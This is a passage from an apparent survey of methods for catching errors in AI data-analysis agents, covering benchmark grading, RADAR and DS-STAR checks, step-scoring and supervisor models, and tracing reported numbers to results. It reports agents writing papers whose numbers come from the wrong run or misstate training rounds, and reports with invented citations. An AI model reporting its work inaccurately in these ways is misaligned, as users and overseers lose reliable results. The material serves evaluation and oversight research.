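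A strict comparison of rows can also distort accuracy scores. Venkat and Anjali ran GPT-5.1 on all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, and 54.2% of its results matched the reference exactly. Exact matching rejects a name in place of an ID, or 0.83 in place of 83%. When GPT-5.4 judged the answers instead, accuracy was 72.9%, and with a rebuilt version of the judge it was 82.6%. Each judge excluded some unclear cases. The first judge also marked 10.5% of the reference answers as wrong. That is far below Jin and Zhu's figure, but Jin and Zhu examined a different selection of questions and also counted ambiguity as an error. Venkat and Anjali work for the company that develops the system they tested, though many of their findings are unfavorable to it.

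Matching can also make a system look better than it is, because a wrong query sometimes returns the right rows. Suppose the model replaces `status = 'paid'` with `amount > 50` in the second orders query. The refunded order is the only one in North below 50, so the result is still 20%. The query would give the wrong result as soon as a customer paid for an order of 50 or less. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) calls such matches *silent divergence*.

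A stricter test is to run the model's query and the reference query on several databases with the same columns but different contents. To assess this test, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, had two SQL experts judge two specialized models' answers to the Spider-Realistic questions. The experts judged 15–18% of the answers that passed to be wrong. Of the answers that failed, they judged only about 36% to be wrong, partly because some reference queries were faulty. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions have a faulty reference query.

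Given this estimate, Opus 5.5's score on the same questions looks odd. It matched the reference on 93% of them, which is possible only if it matched a defective reference on at least 10% of the questions. Some defects may not change the result on the benchmark's own data, so a correct query would still match. But Opus also reproduced 92% of the reference queries exactly, so in other cases it may have repeated the mistake.

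### Right answers from wrong computations

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, evaluate the computation separately from the answer. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 questions from BIRD under three sets of instructions. The model either wrote SQL directly, first summarized its intended operations in words, or first wrote a structured plan listing the tables, filters and calculations. A program then made several comparisons:

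- It compared the operations in the executed query with those in the reference query, which stood in for the user's request.
- It compared the model's summary or plan, if there was one, with the executed query.
- It compared the final answer with the query's output.

A *trace* is the record of a computation. A trace passed if the query ran, used real tables and columns, and had no serious mismatch. The answer counted as right if, and only if, the query's result matched the reference result. Some of the counts here are derived from the published totals.

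| Instructions | Right, trace passes | Right, trace fails | Wrong, trace passes | Wrong, trace fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL directly | 9 | 11 | 30 | 50 |
| Summary first | 9 | 13 | 34 | 44 |
| Plan first | 13 | 11 | 27 | 49 |

Of the 66 right answers, 35 had a failing trace, and 91 of the 234 wrong answers had a passing one. Dutta and Moharir suggest that such cases could come from problems in the data, an ambiguous question or a reference that reflects only one defensible reading. As in the other studies, most of the wrong answers were silent, since 183 came from queries that ran and 51 from queries that failed to run.

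The 35 failing traces are not all wrong computations. The program can fail a valid query if it can't show that the query is equivalent to the reference. The questions also come from the part of BIRD where Jin and Zhu found errors in about half the entries, so some mismatches may reflect a bad reference. The numbers are too small to rank the three sets of instructions, and with only 20–24% of answers right, the rates are weak evidence about stronger systems.

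The stated summaries also introduced inconsistencies. When the model wrote a summary first, 83 queries ran, but only 67 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary. When it wrote SQL directly, every answer whose query ran was consistent. A summary could therefore state that refunds are excluded while the figure below it includes them. Unlike a mismatch between a model's explanation and its internal computation, this one is easy to find because the summary and the query are both on record.

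The full method needs a reference query, which a user with a new question doesn't have. A program can still compare the query with a plan, or apply rules that reject a suspicious query before it runs. If the plan for the orders lists "paid orders only", the comparison will show that the first query has no condition on status. But if the plan also leaves out refunds and duplicates, it will match the query, and the 32% will pass the check.

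## Checks made while an agent analyses the data

An agent usually runs several pieces of code before it answers, and an early mistake affects everything after it. If a check happens during the run, the agent can still go back and correct the mistake. In Google's DS-STAR system, a language model judges after each step whether the work so far is enough to answer the question. The RADAR system instead uses an ordinary program to compare the agent's choices with what the system has already observed in the data.

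### A model that judges the plan

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DS-STAR*, divide the work among several roles, each played by a language model:

1. An analyzer writes a short program for each file that prints the file's structure and main contents.
2. A planner uses these descriptions to propose one step, such as loading the orders.
3. A coder turns the plan so far into a program, and the computer runs it.
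4. A judge receives the question, the plan, the code and its output, and answers "sufficient" or "insufficient".
5. If the answer is "insufficient", a router either asks for another step or picks out a faulty one. The system deletes the faulty step and everything after it, and the planner continues from there.

The cycle repeats until the judge approves or the system has completed 20 rounds. Nam and colleagues chose to delete faulty steps because correcting them directly often produced overly complicated replacements, which the router then flagged again.

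Suppose the first plan for the orders is to select North, add up the amounts by quarter and calculate the change. The code returns 32%. The question includes the phrase "counting paid orders once each" and the plan has no such step, so the judge has a good chance of flagging the missing step. If the wording had been only "net revenue", the judge would have to infer that refunds matter.

Nam and colleagues tested the system mainly on DABStep, a benchmark of 450 questions about payment data. Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues (2025) based the questions in *DABstep* on the work of analysts at Adyen, a payments company. An agent gets a table of more than 100,000 transactions, a list of fee rules and a manual that explains the terms. Most of the 72 easy questions need only one dataset. The 378 hard ones require combining several sources and applying rules from the manual, for instance to work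 out how a merchant's fees would change if it moved to another business category. Each answer is marked either right or wrong.

DS-STAR answered 45.2% of the hard questions correctly with Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, while the same model without DS-STAR answered 12.7% correctly. Nam and colleagues also removed or weakened parts of the system.

| Version | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.5% | 45.2% |
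| Judge sees only the question and the plan | 83.3% | 43.9% |
| Judge is a small model, Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| No judge, whole plan written at once | 83.3% | 34.7% |
| No file descriptions | 75.0% | 27.0% |

Removing the judge lowered the score on the hard questions by more than ten points. That version also wrote its whole plan in advance, though, so some of the loss may come from planning without intermediate results. With a judge that could not see the code or its output, the system got only five fewer of the 378 hard questions right than with the normal judge. The judge therefore seems to help mainly by detecting incomplete plans, and only a little by finding mistakes in the results. Describing the files beforehand helped even more than judging.

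### Silent errors that remain

Yan and colleagues audited DS-STAR's failures on 1,054 tasks from DABStep, DA-Code and KramaBench, using a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DA-Code has 500 tasks in cleaning data, exploring data and machine learning. KramaBench has 104 tasks from six fields, including archaeology, law and wildfire prevention, and the agent has to find the relevant files itself, which in astronomy means choosing from 1,556 files. In *KramaBench*, Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues (2025) had each task's solution rebuilt independently by two people who had not designed the task, and then reworded any ambiguous questions.

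This audit found 405 silent errors (69.8%) among 580 runs with a score of zero. The judge had either accepted these analyses or run out of rounds.

The true number of silent errors is probably higher, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero and KramaBench gives partial credit for some answers. In the benchmark's first version, an approximate numeric answer with relative error r scores 1/(1 + r). An answer of 32% when the correct answer is 20% has a relative error of 0.6 and scores 0.625, so the audit would not include it. Yan and colleagues also don't state who classified the failures or how often two people would agree.

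### How RADAR checks an operation

In RADAR, a language model interprets the question and a program does part of the checking. Before anyone asks a question, a program profiles every file and creates a *Source Card*, which lists the file's columns, typical values and other structure. Each sheet of a workbook gets its own entry, with its location. The card also records whether the program inspected all of the content or stopped at a limit. Related files, such as one export per year, form a group so that the system can consider them together.

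The model breaks each question into the pieces of information needed to answer it. A keyword search ranks the groups of files for each piece, and the model chooses among the results. The agent then receives relevant rows and passages with their exact locations, and a note of what the inspection omitted. It keeps access to every file in the chosen groups, including files it has seen nothing from. This could help with failures such as the overlooked tenancies on another tab, since the note at least shows that some content remains unread.

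The agent analyses the data using eight types of operation. For example, `Probe` lists the values in a column and how often each occurs, `Query` runs SQL, and `Answer` submits the result. Each type has fixed fields to fill in. For a query, the agent must write the SQL and name the input tables and the output table. The program records each operation with its inputs and results, so it can look up how many rows a table has or which values a column contains when the agent uses that table again.

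Before running a query, the program applies several rules:

- Every column in the query must exist in one of the input tables or be defined in the query itself.
- A text value in a filter must occur in the column, provided that the program has a complete list of the column's values.
- A query that combines two tables of several rows each must state how to match the rows, or state explicitly that it wants every combination.

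If a query breaks a rule, the program rejects it and returns the reason, the relevant observations and a hint. If the program lacks the evidence for a rule, or can't parse that kind of query, it skips the rule and lets the query run.

The filter rule depends on a precise definition of a complete list. Let d be the number of distinct non-empty values in the column, L the list that `Probe` returned, and τ the longest list the program accepts. The list is complete only if

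$$0 < d \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |L| = |\text{set}(L)| = d$$

Here |L| is the length of the list and set(L) is the list without repeats. The list must therefore contain each distinct value exactly once and stay within the limit. In the orders table, the first two rows are "paid" and the third is "refunded". An agent that has previewed only the first two rows has no grounds for rejecting a filter on "refunded". Once `Probe` has returned "paid" and "refunded" as the full list, the program can safely reject a filter on "Paid" or "returned".

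The matching rule addresses a mistake made by one of the other agents that Yan and colleagues tested. Asked to put two top-five rankings side by side, the agent combined the two tables without a matching condition. The database therefore paired each of the five rows in one table with all five in the other, producing a neat table of 25 rows, most of them meaningless. When the agent in RADAR tried the same thing, the program already had a record of two five-row inputs and found no condition linking them. It rejected the query, and the agent then matched the entries by rank.

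Other problems appear only after an operation has run. If a filter or a join returns no rows, the program examines the values involved and attaches a diagnosis. An empty result can be correct, so the agent decides whether to accept it. In another case, a join silently dropped a year from the results because one table had no matching entry. An inspection recorded by RADAR revealed the missing year, and the agent repaired the query.

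A model can also repair SQL that fails with an error. It is told to preserve the query's purpose, and the program rejects any repair that uses different source tables. But the program does not compare the queries' conditions, so it could accept a repair that dropped `status = 'paid'`, although the records keep both versions.

### The refund and the duplicate under these rules

Some faulty queries on the orders table would fail RADAR's rules, but the one that returns 32% would not.

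| Fault in the query | Result if it runs | Under RADAR's rules |
|---|---|---|
| `area` instead of `region` | error | rejected |
| `'Paid'` instead of `'paid'` | empty value | rejected, if a complete list of statuses exists |
| Joins the instalments with no condition | every order paired with every instalment | rejected |
| Joins the instalments by order number | +95% | runs |
| No condition on `status` | −4% | runs |
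| No `DISTINCT` | +65% | runs |
| Neither of the two | +32% | runs |

The program can test a filter value only if the query contains a filter, so it has nothing to look up when the agent forgets to exclude refunds. The duplicate passes because B2's two rows are valid rows in an existing table. Joining the instalments by order number also passes, because the query states how to match the rows and the rule does not check whether a match will count an order twice.

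The agent might still notice both problems. If it uses `Probe` on the order numbers, it will see that B2 occurs twice, and if it uses `Probe` on the status column, it will see that one order was refunded. But the agent has to decide to look at those columns and then understand how the values affect net revenue.

A company could add its own rules, such as blocking any revenue query that doesn't filter on status or that uses a table with repeated order numbers. Someone who knows the data would have to write these rules, and the rules could cause false alarms. For example, order numbers are supposed to repeat in a table with one row for each product in an order.

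### Results, and which errors disappeared

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with six other agents, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DS-STAR was the strongest of the six on DABStep, on DA-Code, and on KramaBench when the agents received the right files.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| KramaBench, agent finds the files | 48.4% | 72.3% |
| KramaBench, right files supplied | 58.0% | 74.7% |
| DA-Code | 46.4% | 52.9% |
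| DABStep, easy | 86.1% | 80.6% |
| DABStep, hard | 22.8% | 47.1% |
| Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no result delivered | 84 | 24 |

When the agents had to find the files, the best competitor, Hugging Face's smolagents Deep Research, scored 53.2%. Human experts scored 76.8% on the same tasks. The best system in the 2026 version of *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues) reached 55%.

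Silent errors fell by 28.6%. RADAR also delivered a result more often than DS-STAR did, so the drop did not come from giving up more often. It kept its lead on KramaBench with other models, scoring 73.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna, against 61.0% for the next best agent, and 46.0% with the older GPT-4.1 mini, against 35.9%.

The gain on DABStep is harder to interpret. RADAR answered about 92 more hard questions correctly, but Egg and colleagues made all 378 hard questions by varying 23 core questions, such as by changing the month or the merchant. If each core question has about 16 variants, solving six more core questions would explain the whole gain. RADAR also answered four fewer of the 72 easy questions correctly, which could be chance. Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard* has closed its list of validated results to new entries and announced a second version of the benchmark.

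DS-STAR may also have done worse here than it could have. Nam and colleagues reported that it scored 28.6% on the hard questions with DeepSeek-V3, an older model, whereas Yan and colleagues got 22.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models differ in more than age, so this doesn't prove that the comparison was unfair, but it is a reason for some caution about the size of RADAR's lead.

The audit sorted silent errors by their main cause. These are shares of the runs that delivered a result:

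| Silent error | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| All types | 41.8% | 28.1% |

The number of runs with transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, while the number with errors of scope or selection fell only from about 171 to 161. Transformation errors therefore account for roughly 80 of the 116 silent errors that disappeared. Errors of scope or selection make up more than half of the silent errors that remain.

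This is probably because a bad transformation often leaves evidence in the data. For example, two five-row tables turn into 25 rows, a year disappears, or a filter matches nothing. A program can detect all of these without knowing the purpose of the question. A wrong scope usually leaves no such evidence, because you can only tell from the question that the refunded order should be excluded. RADAR deliberately leaves the choice of scope to the language model, so its rules can do little when the model chooses wrongly.

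To find out which parts of RADAR helped, Yan and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | KramaBench | DA-Code | DABStep | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.3% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 289 |
| No checks, feedback or repair | 64.6% | 50.6% | 42.2% | 377 |
| No initial evidence from the files | 61.6% | 48.9% | 44.2% | 409 |

Showing the agent good evidence at the start prevented more silent errors than checking its operations did. Similarly, in DS-STAR the file descriptions mattered more than the judge. The middle version removed all the checks, the feedback and the repairs together, so we can't tell how much the rejections contributed on their own. Yan and colleagues also don't report how often each rule fired or how often it stopped a valid query. Without a catch rate and a false alarm rate, it is hard to predict how the rules would perform on other data.

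The checks did not make the analyses expensive. On KramaBench, RADAR's model calls cost $1.16 for all 104 tasks and each task took 89 seconds on average, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds for DS-STAR. Comparing a filter with a list of values requires no call to a language model, and an agent that starts with the right evidence may need fewer attempts.

### Models trained to score each step

A third approach is to train a model, called a *process reward model*, to score each step of an analysis. This has worked well in mathematics, but Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found that existing process reward models did poorly on data analysis because they missed silent errors and penalized harmless exploration. In one example of a silent error, a map was supposed to show a 5.5 km zone around proposed roads. The code printed a message that the map had been saved,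 but the zone was not on it. An example of harmless exploration is an agent guessing a column name, getting an error and then looking up the right name. This does very little harm, but the scoring models often treated the error as fatal.

Qiu and colleagues trained a small model, DataPRM, to deal with both problems. It can run its own code on the data and ask other models about documents and images. It gives a sound step 1 point, a correctable mistake 0.5 and an irrecoverable one 0. Its more than 7,000 training examples came from questions where four attempts by the same agent had not all given the same answer. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, assigned the training scores, which matched human judgments 86% of the time in 100 spot checks.

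The main test was *best-of-N* selection, in which an agent answers the same question N times and the scoring model picks one of the answers. A simple alternative is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. The table gives accuracy on DABStep.

| How the answer is chosen | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on mathematics | 29.6% | 26.9% | 24.0% |
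| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| The agent's own model scores the steps | 35.6% | 37.6% | 39.8% |
| DataPRM | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

With the mathematics model, accuracy fell as the number of attempts rose. More attempts provide more right answers to choose from, but also more wrong ones that could get a high score. DataPRM improved with more attempts, though at N = 16 it got only 13 more of the 450 questions right than a majority vote did. A version that could not run code on the data got nine fewer right than the full model. The benefit of running code is therefore small, and it is uncertain because many of the questions are variants of each other.

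Correcting an analysis in progress is a different task from choosing among finished ones, and in one test an agent scored lower with DataPRM's feedback than without it. Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPRA*, gave the agent this feedback while it worked on prediction contests from the website Kaggle. On 38 easier contests, the agent's best of five attempts beat an average of 60.8% of the leaderboard without the feedback and 54.6% with it. On 54 harder ones, the figures were 25.5% and 23.1%. DataPRM's training did not focus on such tasks. It also judges steps one by one, so it may miss problems that extend over many steps, such as an agent settling for the first model that works.

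Naik and colleagues built a system in which a second agent supervises the first. Every 10 or 20 turns, the supervisor reviews the work against a list of common failures, runs its own tests on the files, and reports only the relevant problems. In one contest to classify voice clips, a wrong file path made every test clip load as silence. The agent labeled all 158,538 clips "unknown", and its log contained no error. The supervisor noticed that all the clips had the same predicted probabilities, traced this to the path, and told the agent how to fix it.

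This supervisor raised the average result from 60.8% to 69.0% on the easier contests and from 25.5% to 36.1% on the harder ones. A supervisor that could read files but not run tests reached 63.0% and 31.8%, respectively. The difference between the two supervisors was statistically significant only on the easier contests.

The supervisor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the agent on a smaller open-weight model, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model's advice. Much of that advice was to try better prediction methods, which can raise a contest score without correcting an error. The timing of reviews also mattered. In a test with one attempt per contest, the average was 48.4% without reviews, 52.7% with a review every 5 turns, 56.4% with one every 10 turns, and 49.9% with one every 20. Frequent reviews may interrupt the agent too much, while late ones leave less time to act on them. On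 the harder contests, with a review every 20 turns, the supervisor accounted for 75% of the total cost.

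## Tracing the numbers in a report to the results behind them

Even when a query is correct, the model can introduce errors when it writes up the results, such as copying a figure from the wrong run or adding a reference that does not exist. According to the Associated Press's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025), Deloitte Australia would return part of the AU$440,000 it had received for a government report that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and cited nonexistent research papers. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following appropriate review and oversight processes.

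### Splitting a report into claims

The usual way to check a finished text is to split it into single claims, look for evidence on each one, decide whether the evidence supports it, and correct or remove the claims that fail. An influential early version, *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), built on earlier work in fact-checking. It splits biographies written by language models into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. A biography's score is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source, here Wikipedia, supports.

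Whole sentences are too large a unit for tracing claims to results, because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported facts. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did. For example, the sentence "Net revenue in North grew 20%, from 160 to 192, thanks to a marketing campaign" makes four claims, and the orders table supports only the three numbers. A single verdict on the sentence would either accept the unsupported claim about the campaign or reject three correct numbers.

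The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies and Wikipedia, but often not for data analyses. People can disagree about whether a refunded order counts as revenue, and a manager may care more about the campaign than about the other three claims together. The score also measures precision, not recall, so leaving out a bad quarter does not lower a report's score.

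Min and colleagues found that all three systems they tested were less accurate on facts later in a biography than on earlier ones. Those systems are several years old, but if current models' reports show the same pattern, spot checks of the opening page will make a report look more accurate than it is.

### Three questions about a number

Numbers can be checked in more ways than most claims can. A checker can test whether the numbers in a report are consistent with each other, whether they appear in the results, and whether the run that the report describes produced them.

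Checking whether reported numbers agree with each other predates language models. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran a program called statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from psychology papers. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Papers normally print a p-value with the test statistic and degrees of freedom that determine it, so a program can recalculate it. Half of the papers with such tests had at least one p-value that didn't match the recalculated one. One in eight had a mismatch large enough that it may have changed the statistical conclusion.

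Statcheck has to allow for rounding. With 28 degrees of freedom, a test statistic of 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055, so "p < .05" looks wrong. But the 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result. It also needs results to be in a standard format and skips most tables. In a comparison with a manual search, it detected only about two-thirds of the results.

GRIM, a test that Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported mean is possible for the sample size. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the mean must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 3.47. The test doesn't show whether the mean or the sample size is wrong.

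AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* describes how EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after an investigation found that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. The report's figures were also inconsistent, which a reader could see without using statistics: the summary valued the global loyalty points market at more than $200 billion, with 30–50% of the points unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion.

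Suppose an agent analyzing the orders first runs the query that keeps the refund and the duplicate, then corrects the query and reruns it. Its files now contain 200, 264 and 32% from the first run and 160, 192 and 20% from the second.

| Report | What went wrong | First question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| "From 160 to 192, up 32%" | The model mixed the two runs | Do the numbers fit each other? |
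| "From 150 to 180, up 20%" | The model invented the amounts | Do they occur in the results? |
| "From 200 to 264, up 32%" | The model quoted the uncorrected run | Did the right run produce them? |

If the agent never corrects its query, the 32% passes all three tests, since it really does come from the only run there is.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) measures where the unsupported numbers in AI-written research papers come from. It uses the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The benchmark's release includes the files the agents produced, so readers can look for the source of a number. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, had graded each of the 135 submissions four times, and only 21 passed its test of research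 integrity.

The 540 judgments contain few signs of outright cheating. Criteria about hard-coded values, for instance, failed in 1% of cases. Criteria about whether the paper matched the code failed in 52%, and those about whether numbers could be traced failed in 38%. Typical failures were claims of 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and of ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine.

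The researchers then labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result the paper describes | 158 |
| In the files, but from another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) existed in the agent's own files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier publications, and others seem to be the results of calculations that the agent never saved, so the agent did not necessarily invent them.

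Some of the misattributed numbers were related to the claim. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, another credited a new method with the baseline's score, and another presented a single run as an average over three. Other numbers had nothing to do with the claim. A paper on quantum circuits reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that a step had taken, recorded in a log.

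Searching the files for a number is a weak test because they contain so many numbers that almost any number matches. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. When they shifted the last digits of the reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, 88% still matched something. Searching for quotations in extracted records has a similar weakness, because a genuine quotation can be attached to the wrong field.

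### Context and decoys

Their own checker is an ordinary program that also looks at the words around each number:

1. It extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent and at least two significant digits. It also keeps the surrounding 160 characters, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It lists every number in the result files with its label, such as a column header or a log line. It leaves out code and prose, because a number that the agent wrote in its notes is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
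3. It finds the entries that round to the reported number, ignoring those from bulk data.
4. It scores how well each entry's label fits the words in the paper.
5. It repeats the search with ten *decoys*, wrong numbers close to the reported one.

The score in step 4 compares C, the set of words around the number in the paper, with E, the set of words that label the entry:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

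The numerator counts the shared words, and the denominator lowers the scores of long labels that share words with almost any text. The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score. The decoys guard against false matches in files full of similar numbers with similar labels, where any value in the right range would have a plausible match.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`. This match scored 0.38, higher than any of the decoys from 0.8739 to 0.8759, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. The human annotators agreed with both decisions, although 0.11 is very close to the threshold.

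With a threshold this low, the checker can still accept a number with nearly the right label. Suppose the report states that net revenue growth in North was 32%, and the files contain two entries:

- `north_gross_revenue_growth_pct: 32`
- `north_net_revenue_growth_pct: 20`

The words in the report are *net*, *revenue*, *growth* and *North*. Three of them appear in the label for gross revenue, and the report and label contain six different words in total, so the score is 3/(√6 × √4), or 0.61. No decoy matches anything, and the checker certifies the 32%. The label for net revenue fits better, but the checker checks only entries with the reported value, so it never compares the two labels.

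The checker certified 85 of the hand-labeled numbers, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. That percentage may be slightly too high. When one annotator relabeled 20 of the numbers without seeing the earlier labels, five labels changed, all toward "wrong source".

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to label each number using the labeling guide, the number's context in the paper and the three best-matching entries. The catch and false alarm rates here are calculated from the published counts. A number counts as flagged if the check did not accept it.

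| Check | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The number occurs somewhere in the files | 6% | 0% |
| Context score only | 85% | 40% |
| Context score and decoys | 87% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 5% |

The checker detects misattributed numbers almost entirely through the context score. Adding decoys hardly raises that catch rate, but it helps the checker reject invented numbers. The decoys cut the share of numbers certified despite being wrong by construction from 19% to 1.3%.

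Claude Opus 5.5 recognized far more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, but it accepted 19 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 were real numbers from the wrong source. On the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, the checker certified 57, six of them wrongly. Requiring the model to accept each number as well removed five of those six and none of the traceable numbers. The model still depends on the checker, because it is given only the entries that the checker has found.

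Readers should not treat an uncertified number as wrong, because the checker has a high false alarm rate. Of the 126 numbers it did not certify, 80 were traceable. Some were in sentences with several numbers, which dilutes the word overlap, and for others an unrelated log line scored higher. After correction for the makeup of the sample, the checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a paper, so a person or another check has to handle the rest.

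Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 whole submissions. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8–17% in those of the other seven agents. It certified only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, although the benchmark's judge had rated that agent's integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. One possible reason is that only two or three of the judge's criteria for each paper concerned numbers, so it may have checked mainly the headline results.

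The study covers one benchmark, and its annotators were members of the research team. The split between misattributed and missing numbers could be different for business reports. But the researchers also suggest having a program insert each value directly from the result files instead of letting the model retype it, and that remedy should apply widely. For the orders, a template could take the growth rate from the output of the final query, which would keep the 32% from the earlier run out of the text.

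### Keeping a record for each number

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that when models had to name the lines of a document behind their answers, roughly half of the provenance they gave was not verifiable. If the cited lines aren't enough to reproduce the answer, a person who wants to check it has to read the whole document.

*NumTrace* (2026), a method for evaluating AI-written financial reports, uses the agent's logs and sources to record exactly where each number came from, what the report claims it is, and what the source shows it to be. If the report gives 200 as net revenue for Q1, the record would show that 200 is the sum of all orders, including the refund. For a calculated number, the record also includes the formula and the source of every input, so a program can repeat the calculation. The checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues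 can't do this for a percentage that the agent worked out while writing and never saved.

*NumTrace* also identifies the earliest stage of the analysis whose output differs from the right answer. This helps explain why an agent fails, but it requires knowing the right answer already.

### Errors fixed and right claims damaged

After a check rejects a claim, a model can try to rewrite it. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how often this helps or does damage. They wrote 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology, which GPT-5.4 answered without seeing the guidelines. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared each general medical claim with the five guideline passages that a search ranked highest. If GPT-4.1-mini judged that a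 passage contradicted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, up to three times.

The researchers tried four ways of retrieving the passages and ran every question three times with each, for a total of 1,920 runs. They then audited all 606 claims that the verifier flagged in the first round, and a physician confirmed the real errors.

| Verdict of the audit | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| Real error | 284 |
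| Correct, wrongly flagged | 235 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 |
| Based on a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the verifier's 606 flags were real errors, so a study that counted every flag as a hallucination would have reported about twice as many as the verifier correctly detected. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, later judged the same claims. It confirmed 82% of the real errors but also agreed with 113 of the 235 mistaken flags.

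The retrieval method made a modest difference. Many of the 606 flags concern the same claims. The last column counts distinct errors that at least one of the three runs found.

| Passages the verifier could receive | Flags | Real errors among them | Distinct errors found (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, such as a whole table | 141 | 45% | 42 |
| Small, such as one recommendation | 154 | 47% | 42 |
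| Small, from the right guideline only | 157 | 45% | 43 |
| Small, from the right section only | 154 | 51% | 47 |

The last two methods had an advantage because the system was told which part of the guidelines each question came from. Repeating the check helped more than improving the search. A single run found 36–41% of the 59 errors, and three runs together found 71–80%. Each run cost less than two cents.

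Rewriting fixed 38 of the 59 errors and weakened another eight into more defensible statements. But the verifier had also flagged 75 distinct claims that were correct, and rewriting turned 15 of those into errors, about two for every five errors it fixed. These new errors came more from the verifier than from the rewriter, GPT-5.4, which had been instructed to fix problems that did not exist.

Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a real error, but this counts only errors the verifier was still flagging at the end. To estimate what the verifier had missed, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. When weighted for how the researchers chose the sample, the result implies that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a margin of error from 0.7% to 6.7%.

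If 3.2% of the 14,274 claims the verifier accepted were wrong, it missed about 450 errors, or roughly one for every four answers, and caught 284. It would then have caught only about 39% of all errors, though the margin of error runs from 23% to 75%. It wrongly flagged only about 2% of correct claims, but because only about 5% of all claims were wrong, about half of its flags were false alarms.

All five errors the physician found were small deviations from the guidelines. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a program that checked the numbers and the strength of each recommendation against the retrieved passages would have caught four of the five.

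## Models that check their own answers or another model's

Programs can compare numbers and quotations with a source, but they can't easily check whether an analysis answers the right question. Developers often use a language model for that check, either the one that wrote the answer or a second one. A model can assess almost any claim at little cost, but it may have the same weakness that caused the error. For example, when Claude Opus 5.5 checked the numbers in AI-written papers, every unsupported number it accepted was a real number from the wrong source.

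### Asking a model to review its answer

The usual procedure has three prompts. The model answers the question, then critiques its answer, then revises the answer using the critique. It gets no new information at any stage.

Early studies reported large gains from having models correct their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced several of these gains to how researchers ran the tests. Some studies used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. When models revised without the correct answers, their accuracy fell.

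| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school math problems | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
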